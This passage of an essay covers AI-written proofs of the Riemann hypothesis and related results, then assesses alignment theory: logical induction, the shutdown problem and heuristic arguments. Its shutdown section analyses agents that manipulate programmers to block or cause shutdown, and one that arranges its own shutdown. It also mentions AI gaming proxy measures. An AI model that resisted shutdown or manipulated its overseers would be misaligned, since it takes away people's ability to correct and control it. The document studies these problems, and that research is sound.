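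Ideas that other people can reuse are stronger evidence, partly because reusing them helps check them. Number theorists later used Taylor and Wiles's method to finish proving the modularity conjecture. If the method had contained a serious error, someone would probably have noticed a problem in one of the later proofs.

None of these signs guarantees that a proof is complete. Wiles had all three in his favour in June 1993, when his proof still had a gap. Experts use the signs to judge whether a strategy is promising, so they remain useful even when a computer has already confirmed the theorem. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had a Lean proof that a simpler set of fluid equations can break down. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version he saw "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One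 of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. But he understood it, and Gamburd reports that he explained the main ideas to Tao over the telephone in half an hour.

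## Theorems proved but not understood

Thurston argued that progress in mathematics is a gain in people's understanding. By this standard, a correct proof that nobody can follow should count as little progress. In November 2026 mathematicians received such a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes this limit as the best possible. Below 10<sup>18</sup>, for example, the usual formula predicts about 24.7 quadrillion primes. The hypothesis implies an error of at most about 1.65 billion, and the actual error is about 22 million.

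On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track primes by their remainders. He released no paper, only 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean code. An expert told Quanta Magazine that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

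That evening, Sutherland (2026) at MIT reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled and that two independently written checking programs had accepted the whole proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal statement was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have substituted a weaker one. Two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that, assuming set theory, they cannot accept a false proof.

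Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and several accounts repeated the figure. According to Adrien (2026), in *Hypothèse de Riemann*, Alpöge admitted on 23 November that the page count was a joke, and apologised. The joke had no bearing on whether the proof was correct. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he had gone for length. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages but gives no source.

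Neither figure is very informative about the mathematics. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 300,000 lines meant for reading and a compact one of about 76,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact version proves the same five theorems, though it is less than half of one per cent as long as the original.

Specialists can already follow the end of the argument, which deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a sum over prime powers. The bound rules out zeros with real part greater than 1/2, and the nontrivial zeros come in pairs with real parts β and 1 − β, so none can have a real part below 1/2 either. The hard part is proving the bound. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes chains of "theta lifts", which each turn an automorphic form with one group of symmetries into a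 form with another. A chain has about √x lifts, or a thousand when x is a million. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard's summary that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

About six weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had announced a weaker theorem, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists understood much faster. Under this hypothesis, there is a fixed number θ less than 1 such that no zero of the zeta function has a real part greater than θ. The full Riemann hypothesis is the case θ = 1/2.

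Riemann's formula for counting primes contains a wave for each zero. If the zero has real part β, the height of its wave near x is roughly x<sup>β</sup>. Before October nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1, so some waves could have been almost as large as the count. If θ, the least upper bound of the zeros' real parts, is 0.9, then ignoring minor factors, the error in the count near 10<sup>1000</sup> is about 10<sup>100</sup> times smaller than the count, compared with 10<sup>500</sup> times smaller if θ is 1/2, as the Riemann hypothesis implies. Most arguments that assume the hypothesis only need the error to be smaller than the count by some fixed power of x, so either value is enough.

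Square numbers give an example. Apart from 0, squares leave only the remainders 1, 2 and 4 on division by 7, so 3 is the smallest number that is not the remainder of a square. Now suppose that every number up to y is the remainder of a square on division by a large prime q. Consider the sum of the logarithms of the primes up to y, each with a plus sign if the prime is such a remainder and a minus sign if it is not. Every sign is plus, so the sum is about y. But the zeros of a Dirichlet L-function control this sum, and if none has real part above θ, the sum is at most about y<sup>θ</sup> log q. Therefore y cannot be much larger than (log q)<sup>1/(1 − θ)</sup>.

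For a prime with 1,000 digits, that is about 5 million if θ = 1/2 and about 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> if θ = 0.9. The second bound is far worse, but David Burgess's bound from 1957, which assumes nothing about zeros, is around 10<sup>152</sup>. Both of the smaller bounds grow like a fixed power of the number of digits, which is often all that an application requires. (This example needs the quasi-hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions as well as for zeta.)

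Some consequences do depend on the exact value of θ. The full hypothesis guarantees a prime within a distance of roughly √x after x. With θ = 0.9 the guaranteed distance would be about x<sup>0.9</sup>, which is weaker than the x<sup>0.525</sup> that Roger Baker, Glyn Harman and János Pintz proved in 2001 without any unproved assumption.

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that the "vast majority" of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof was one of 377 results that OpenAI announced on the same day, and Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford considered it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far. Number theorists had expected that any proof would need new concepts. Less than two weeks after the announcement, they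 had found that this one combined known ideas in a surprising way and relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered.

These two cases suggest that human guidance doesn't necessarily make an AI proof easier to understand. In Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a digest of early reactions, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The quasi-Riemann proof was easier to absorb, probably because specialists already knew its ingredients. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, and hardly anyone knows all of that.

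### The argument that this is not progress

De Toffoli and Duede call the Riemann proof an empty triumph. They argue that proof differs from scientific evidence because a mathematician can in principle go through a proof alone and believe the theorem without trusting anybody. In their view, this is possible only if the proof is intelligible, so that she can grasp its ideas, and shareable, so that she can pass them on. For most of history nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true. If nobody grasps the ideas in Alpöge's code, people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis are relying on checking programs and on the people who ran them. They know that the hypothesis is true but do not have a proof in the sense that mathematicians value.

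The weak point is the phrase "in principle". De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians routinely trust one another about work outside their own fields, so they cannot require each believer to have checked the proof. But people can in principle check Lean code too. At a minute a line and eight hours a day, reading 17 million lines would take about 97 years without a day off, and reading the compact version would take a little over five months, not counting the parts of Mathlib it uses. Someone who did this would no longer depend on testimony, but would probably still not know why the theorem is true. The objection to the Riemann proof is therefore better stated as a concern about understanding than about trust.

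In a declaration published in September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists hold that the primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding, and that famous problems are landmarks by which mathematicians measure it. Solving one used to be "a certain sign of new insights", because people could not find the solution without them. The medallists argue that AI systems can now find solutions without people gaining any insight, so a solution is no longer a sign of progress.

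They also argue that such solutions can do harm. Supervisors often choose problems to develop students' skills, and somebody who already has the answer has less reason to spend years on the question. Companies announce solutions in a rush, with no time to isolate the new ideas or cite the earlier work they used. The new ideas never become "fully alive" unless willing mathematicians take them up and connect them to the rest of the subject.

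The historical claim is a little too strong. Many people felt they had learned very little from Appel and Haken's 1976 solution of the four-colour problem, so solutions were an imperfect sign of insight long before 2026. The claim that understanding is the primary goal is more important, and Gowers disagreed with the signatories about it. Without that claim, the argument shows only that solutions no longer guarantee understanding, and they could still be worth having.

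### What a bare answer is worth

Knowing whether a statement is true has some value even to a mathematician who doesn't know why. How much depends on what people believed before. Almost all number theorists expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so they learned little from the answer alone. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a few weeks earlier was more informative because it contradicted what many researchers had assumed, and some had to rethink related beliefs.

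Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is also worth more than most bare answers, because mathematicians had already proved so much by assuming it. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that the bound of 1.65 billion on the count of primes follows from the hypothesis, and the bound is now a theorem with no assumptions. In the same year Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which depended on the generalised hypothesis. In 1990 Eric Bach showed that, under that hypothesis, running the test with every number up to 2(log n)<sup>2</sup> is enough to expose an n that is not prime. For a number with 1,000 digits, that takes at most about 10.6 million trials. Computers already used a version of the test with random trials, so the new guarantee changes little in practice.

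Some conditional theorems remain conditional. Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of Emil Artin's conjecture on primitive roots assumes the hypothesis for a wider family of functions than the Dirichlet L-functions in Alpöge's theorem. Artin's conjecture implies, for instance, that there are infinitely many primes p for which the decimal expansion of 1/p takes p − 1 digits to repeat, as 1/7 = 0.142857… does. Alpöge expects his method to extend further. De Toffoli and Duede could add that each newly unconditional theorem now relies on a step that nobody can explain, which is true, but that step had no proof at all before November.

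A more hopeful reply is that the explanation may come later. Mathematicians got most of their insight into Szemerédi's theorem from the proofs that followed his. Yates compares the Riemann proof to move 37, the move with which the program AlphaGo startled the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players went on to study how such programs play and adopted some of their ideas. There are early signs of something similar with the Riemann proof. The Lean proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it. But Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years, and the explanation will come only if people are willing to do that work. They will be for the Riemann hypothesis, but they may not be for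 most of the other 376 results in OpenAI's October announcement.

Defenders of AI proofs also point to the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians count as one of their great achievements although no single person has absorbed all of its 10,000 or more pages. The comparison is only partly fair, because the people who wrote each part understood it and could answer questions about it. In the weeks after 20 November, nobody could do this for the hardest part of the Riemann proof.

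But readability alone is not enough. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. The code is better evidence about whether the hypothesis is true, though mathematicians might still learn more number theory from the draft.

### Tao's five stages

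In his 2026 lecture, Tao treats problem solving as a sequence of stages. He begins with the simplest goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and asks what would go wrong if people pursued nothing else. They would produce many false proofs, like those of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians regularly receive by email, so proofs also have to be verified. People might then accumulate correct proofs that nobody understands. The website that collects Erdős's problems already had dozens of AI-written proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for. So authors must also explain their proofs clearly.

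Clear writing can still leave readers with little. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the new ones. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. When people write, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows where they struggled, and so where a reader should slow down. As a student he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and by fighting through such papers he learned how Bourgain thought. (AI exposition is not always bad. In a controlled trial that Tao describes, referees judged both correctness and writing, and at least one of four systems passed on seven of ten research problems.)

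The fourth and fifth stages are digestion and canonicalization, when other mathematicians use the result and eventually put it in textbooks. AI companies also have an interest in canonicalization, because their models learned mathematics from the textbooks and theories it produced.

Speeding up one stage leads to a backlog at the next. Tao expects AI proofs to pile up faster than people can check them, then checked proofs faster than anyone can write them up, and written ones faster than volunteer referees can read them. On this view the Riemann proof is incomplete progress, because it got through the first two stages in a day but two weeks later had barely begun the third.

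Tao explains this with Goodhart's law, quoting the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Solved problems were a usable proxy for the profession's other goals because of how people solve problems, but they can stop being one when someone optimises for solutions alone. Tao gives two reasons to expect this from AI. The systems are trained to produce output that looks satisfactory, so they are unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is supposed to measure. Companies also earn publicity and money from results they can announce.

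Pursuing solutions can also lead to understanding, as it did with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI was seeking a solution there too, and within two weeks specialists had gained a new view of their own techniques. But it was the most famous of 377 results, and it used methods that active researchers knew well. It is probably better evidence of what can happen when experts pay attention than of what usually happens.

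Tao proposes that mathematicians should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a program has verified it. Applying this rule strictly to the Riemann proof could have delayed the explanation that Tao wants. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered parts of the argument that Claude supplied. If he had waited until he mastered them, Rubinstein could not have begun his guide the next day. Alpöge arguably kept to the spirit of the rule, since he released only the code and thought it would be inappropriate to post an unreadable paper.

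The later stages matter even when a result is very short, as Tao's digestion of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture illustrates. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that if a polynomial map over the complex numbers has the same non-zero Jacobian determinant everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches small regions. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y<sup>2</sup>, y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y<sup>2</sup>, y) undoes it.

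Refuting this takes only the formulas for a map with constant determinant and two points that it sends to the same place. A computer algebra program can confirm both facts, so Tao's first two stages can be over almost as soon as someone writes down the formulas. Checking them shows that the conjecture is false, but not how somebody could have thought of the map, what makes its determinant constant, or whether it belongs to a family. Digestion means answering these questions. Some answers are easy. For example, leaving an extra variable unchanged turns a counterexample in n variables into one in n + 1. Finding a reason for the formulas is much harder, and a student who meets the counterexample in a textbook will need that reason more than the calculation.

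### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians have also had to decide who should be named as the author of such results. The closest they have to an agreed position is the Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a 2025 workshop and was published in June 2026 with 23 recommendations. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and thousands of mathematicians have signed it. The declaration reserves credit and responsibility for people, on the grounds that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. It also asks authors to disclose their use of AI, to look for the earlier work that a result relied on, and to say so if they cannot trace it.

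AI companies differ in whom they list as authors. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has signed its recent results as a company, without naming anyone. A spokesperson said one such paper came from "everyone at OpenAI". Anthropic lists Claude as an author, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers. The Leiden rule is easiest to apply to a paper like DeepMind's, and harder to apply when nobody at the company had the main idea. Gowers wrote in July that an OpenAI model's solution to a geometry problem used highly non-trivial human mathematics, but that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

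Credit for the Riemann proof is harder still to assign, because Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards it for weeks, but by his own account Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A name on a paper used to mean that someone had the idea, wrote the proof and could answer questions about it. Here Alpöge can claim part of the idea, Claude wrote most of the proof, and for now nobody can answer all the questions. To reward understanding, one might reasonably give a large share of the eventual credit to whoever first explains the upper bound, as Jaffe and Quinn wanted for people who complete other people's sketches.

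About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI. Johannes Schmitt, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, thinks the true share is higher, because some people publish long technical papers outside their own field that show signs of AI writing but do not disclose it. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each submission, often under the label "contributed by" instead of as an author. Contributors must disclose how much of the text an AI system wrote and how much of it they understand.

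## Three results in alignment theory, judged by mathematicians' criteria

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Most work on it is experimental. Researchers train a model, observe how it behaves and adjust the training. Conceptual alignment research instead uses definitions, arguments and theorems, often to study things that experiments cannot yet reach, such as a system more capable than any that exists or a failure too rare to turn up in tests.

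Three pieces of this work contain enough mathematics to be compared with progress on a conjecture. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, produced two of them, logical induction and the first formal account of the shutdown problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, studies the third, heuristic arguments.

### Prices for unproved statements

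Zhang's theorem on gaps between primes probably made many people more confident that there are infinitely many twin primes. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues ask how much more confident it should have made them. Ordinary probability theory can't be used to answer this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. This follows from the axioms of arithmetic, as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be certain of it without calculating anything. But a real reasoner who has not worked out the digit should give 7 a probability of about 10 per cent.

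Since at least 1950, researchers had been listing properties that a good theory of uncertainty about mathematical statements should have. Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the list with a single criterion about a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. Meanwhile a slow process proves one theorem after another. Traders, which are programs that run in polynomial time, buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader exploits the market if, over all the ways of calling statements true or false that are consistent with the theorems proved so far, its worst possible loss stays below a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market.

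For example, suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" stayed at 20 cents for every n. A cautious trader could sell a few shares at a time, pay out $1 on about one in ten, and gain about 10 cents a share forever. So if no fast program can predict the digits, the price must approach 10 cents.

The main theorem is that an algorithm can compute such prices. Each day it merges the traders considered so far into one, capping what each can lose. It then looks for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Traders have to adjust their orders continuously as prices change, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a classical result in topology, guarantees that suitable prices exist.

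Many of the properties on the old lists follow. The probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and the algorithm learns patterns among statements long before it could check them one by one. It also handles statements about itself. For example, one can write, for each day, a statement that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. If the price were clearly lower, the statement would be true and the share a bargain, while if it were clearly higher, the statement would be false and the share overpriced, so over time the price approaches 50 cents.

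Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their account is "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since the algorithm wastes resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run. The second limitation matters because, as they also prove, a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. The criterion therefore permits any level of confidence on the day Zhang announced his proof.

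Logical induction most resembles a framework, among the things mathematicians give credit for, because one definition accounts for many properties that people had wanted separately. "Logical Induction" describes the result as a partial solution, but it also notes that nobody knew what would count as a full one, so it is hard to say how partial it is.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is a shorter version of the original paper by the same team. Other researchers have used the idea, though mostly to study idealised reasoners. The original algorithm does not make decisions, and in 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a related theory for agents that do. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of its literature, then proposes a different kind of bet for statements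 that may never be proved or disproved. It is hard to find anyone who has used logical induction to make an actual AI system safer.

### The shutdown button

An AI system with a goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then achieve less of that goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether a designer could remove that reason instead of restraining a system that has it. They studied an agent that gives every outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. They wanted a utility function that meets five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, and it should have no incentive to prevent the press or to cause it. Any new agents it builds should also obey the button, and otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

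Giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down does not work. Suppose normal work is worth 10 to it and the programmers will press the button with probability one half. The agent can talk them into pressing with probability 10 per cent or 90 per cent instead, but doing so lowers the value of its work to 9. If shutting down is worth 0, leaving the programmers alone has an expected value of 5 and talking them out of pressing has 8.1. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving them alone gives 15 and provoking them gives 18.9. Only when the reward is close to 10 does the agent gain nothing from either kind of manipulation. Soares and colleagues prove in general that a reward that is too low or too high gives the agent an incentive to manipulate the programmers. Programmers can't choose the right number in advance, because the value of carrying on changes whenever the agent has good or bad luck.

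Stuart Armstrong, one of the four researchers, had proposed a correction that adjusts itself. If U<sub>N</sub> is the normal utility and U<sub>S</sub> the utility for shutting down, the agent receives, on top of U<sub>S</sub>, the amount

E[U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses] − E[U<sub>S</sub> if somebody presses],

where E means the expected value given the agent's first action. The agent then expects the same total in both cases. It shuts down on command and will pay nothing to make a press more or less likely.

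Unfortunately, the agent will also give up nothing to stay controllable. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, because the correction makes up for whatever it would lose by leaving them running.

The agent also plans as if the button will never be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it values watching the toss at 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the agent values this plan at 10. It therefore arranges its own shutdown whenever the outcome is bad, which breaks the third requirement.

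*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes these results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility, and most of the proofs take only a few lines. This is a weak objection, since Erdős's coin-tossing argument is short too. A stronger one is that the 2015 paper contains no solution. It concludes that the problem is "wide-open" and that researchers might have to abandon utility maximisation. Its lasting contribution is a problem that others could work on, stated precisely enough to show that a natural proposal fails.

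The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in 2024 with theorems that apply to many kinds of agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a central case, in which an agent can press the shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, including that its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that it plans by reasoning backwards from its final choice. He proves that such an agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers overall to stay on, and will cause it to be pressed if it prefers overall to shut down.

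An agent with no preference between shutting down and staying on would neither resist shutdown nor seek it. But if the agent can rank any two outcomes, a small change can break this indifference. Suppose it values finishing 5 tasks and shutting down exactly as much as finishing 10 and staying on. If it can finish a sixth task before shutting down, it now prefers to shut down and will give something up to do so. Thornley therefore drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. People can't always do this either. Someone torn between two careers usually stays torn after one employer offers a hundred dollars more. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for equally long. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a game in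 which a human sends the agent a shutdown instruction along with information about what the human wants.

Thornley's theorems work much like barrier results. Anyone who proposes a shutdownable agent has to say which assumption it breaks, just as anyone who claims to have proved P ≠ NP has to say which step fails with an oracle. The theorems may be more helpful than barrier results, since dropping an assumption suggests a design. But complexity theorists can check whether a proof relativizes, whereas nobody has an equally good test of whether a trained neural network has transitive preferences or plans backwards. The theorems do not apply to a network that has neither property, and such a network may still resist shutdown for other reasons.

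Some philosophers take nearly the opposite approach. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI system the goal of shutting itself down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped human control. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system might manipulate people into pressing its shutdown button. The philosophers reply that this problem is not so serious.

### Rules for heuristic arguments

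Number theorists argue for the twin prime conjecture by first treating the primality of p and p + 2 as independent, then correcting for known connections. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether such reasoning can have exact rules, as proof does. They start from the principle that when two quantities have no known connection, the best estimate of the average of their product is the product of their averages. A later argument can overturn this estimate. For example, treating the primality of p and p + 1 as independent predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in each pair is even.

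Christiano and colleagues sampled the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They thought they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three-quarters of the conjectures, though they warn readers not to take the figure too seriously. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that few people had tried to formalise such arguments before. The closest attempt was by Tao, who used the principle in 2012 to make a heuristic case for the abc conjecture.

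Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a program that always gives a best guess and revises it as people supply more arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no answer unless it accepts a proof. They list six properties the estimator should have, including that its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, its estimates should be consistent with any proofs it is given, and repeating an argument should not change an estimate.

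Simple candidates fail, such as an estimator that takes the midpoint of whatever range people can prove. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to analyse. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 0 or 1, so the estimator gives each ½. The four estimates add up to 2, but exactly one product is 1, so the true total is 1. The paper reports no estimator with all six properties. Two of the properties are informal, so it isn't yet clear what would count as a proof that an estimator has them.

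In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* drew a sharper question from a principle that Gowers had suggested, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation. The paper replaces digits with reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n zeros and ones into a different string of the same length. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 such outputs would be expected. If the outputs were random, the chance of getting none would be less than one in 10<sup>444</sup>. Some circuits have none for an obvious reason, such as the circuit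 that swaps every 0 and 1.

The conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts every circuit with this property when given a short piece of advice suited to that circuit, but rejects 99 per cent of random circuits whatever advice it gets. The advice serves as an explanation. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a problem like finding 300 mutual friends has no solution, there is a short proof of that. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false, so the 1 per cent allowance is important. ARC discarded an earlier version, about circuits that output 1 on every input, partly because a program could do well by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation.

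People outside ARC have worked on the conjecture, which is some evidence that it is a good one. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version for neural networks. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they show that a network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the function that each unit applies to its input is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve. The tanh function meets this condition, but the widely used ReLU function meets it only after a shift.

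ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. Progress would then mean finding a checking program that looks right, which is unusual for a mathematical conjecture. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks have explanations of the kind it wants.

### Beating random samples

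By June 2026 ARC had a more testable aim, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the Matching Sampling Principle. People normally estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. The principle is that, for typical networks of any given design, one can do at least as well by analysing the network itself, without assuming that unseen inputs behave like those already tried.

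Selberg's odd and even numbers are a good example. If each whole number up to a million scores +1 when it has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, the average score is −0.00053. Estimating that average from a sample of 100 numbers gives a typical error of about 0.1. Guessing 0, on the presumption that the two kinds balance, gives an error nearly 200 times smaller without looking at any numbers.

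*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for simple neural networks with random weights. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, each unit's average, how pairs of units vary together, and higher-order statistics called cumulants. It treats cumulants above a chosen order as zero. For two quantities, a zero cumulant means no correlation, so this extends the presumption of independence. For networks of fixed depth with n units per layer, the method reaches a small enough error about n times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

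Of the three programmes, ARC's comes closest to what number theorists would call a technique. Christiano and colleagues described the method in an appendix in 2022, and Wu and colleagues later proved a theorem about it and showed that it has a measurable advantage. An outsider can check that advantage without sharing ARC's views about AI, and ARC has set up a public contest to improve on its algorithms.

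As a partial result, though, it has the usual weakness of special cases. Random networks lack the structure that training creates, which is what ARC needs to explain. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". ARC also hopes to detect when a model performs well for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this goal as a precise conjecture.

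ARC has been fairly open to criticism. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about the agenda's difficulties. A vocal critic wrote *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* after spending about three months at ARC and partly changing position.

Christiano, who returned in 2026 to run ARC, says in *Returning to ARC* that the programme rests on two bets, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding explanations for trained networks is practical. He thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. By comparison, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul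 Christiano*, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

| Work | Closest kind of progress | Who has taken it up | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Framework | Theorists of idealised reasoners | Guarantees about any particular day |
| The five shutdown requirements | New open problem | Philosophers and decision theorists | A design that meets all five |
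| Thornley's theorems | Barrier result | Designers of agents with incomplete preferences | A way to test real systems against the assumptions |
| No-coincidence conjecture | Conjecture | A few outside theorists | A checking program |
| Cumulant method for random networks | Technique and partial result | Mainly ARC so far | Trained networks |

### What outside reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to judge MIRI's theoretical work before deciding how much to give it. MIRI chose five results from the previous eighteen months, favouring work by its newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had asked. Four of the five were about assigning probabilities to logical statements, and one of those was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

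Open Philanthropy sent each of the four written papers to two of its four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a staff member, reviewed logical induction after MIRI presented it in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying whether the research would make AI safer. He, two colleagues and the four advisers then met for a day to discuss the reviews.

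The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They made an exception for a paper on computer systems that reason about themselves, and disagreed sharply about another paper. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial, especially if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered, and called its judgment of the work's relevance particularly tentative.

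MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. That is plausible, since a long conversation conveys more than a manuscript does, and the most optimistic adviser, Christiano, had thought about these questions longest. But the prediction also means that, by MIRI's own account, a poor review is uninformative. Mochizuki defended his proof similarly, saying that his critics had misunderstood his theory. In its public reply, MIRI attributed part of the disagreement to strategy, since it was more pessimistic than the reviewers about aligning advanced AI without theory more principled than current machine learning.

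A year later Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes the change largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance. Open Philanthropy also worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had made more grants in the area by then. Logical induction did the most to change the assessment, although it was the result that had received the least outside review in 2016.

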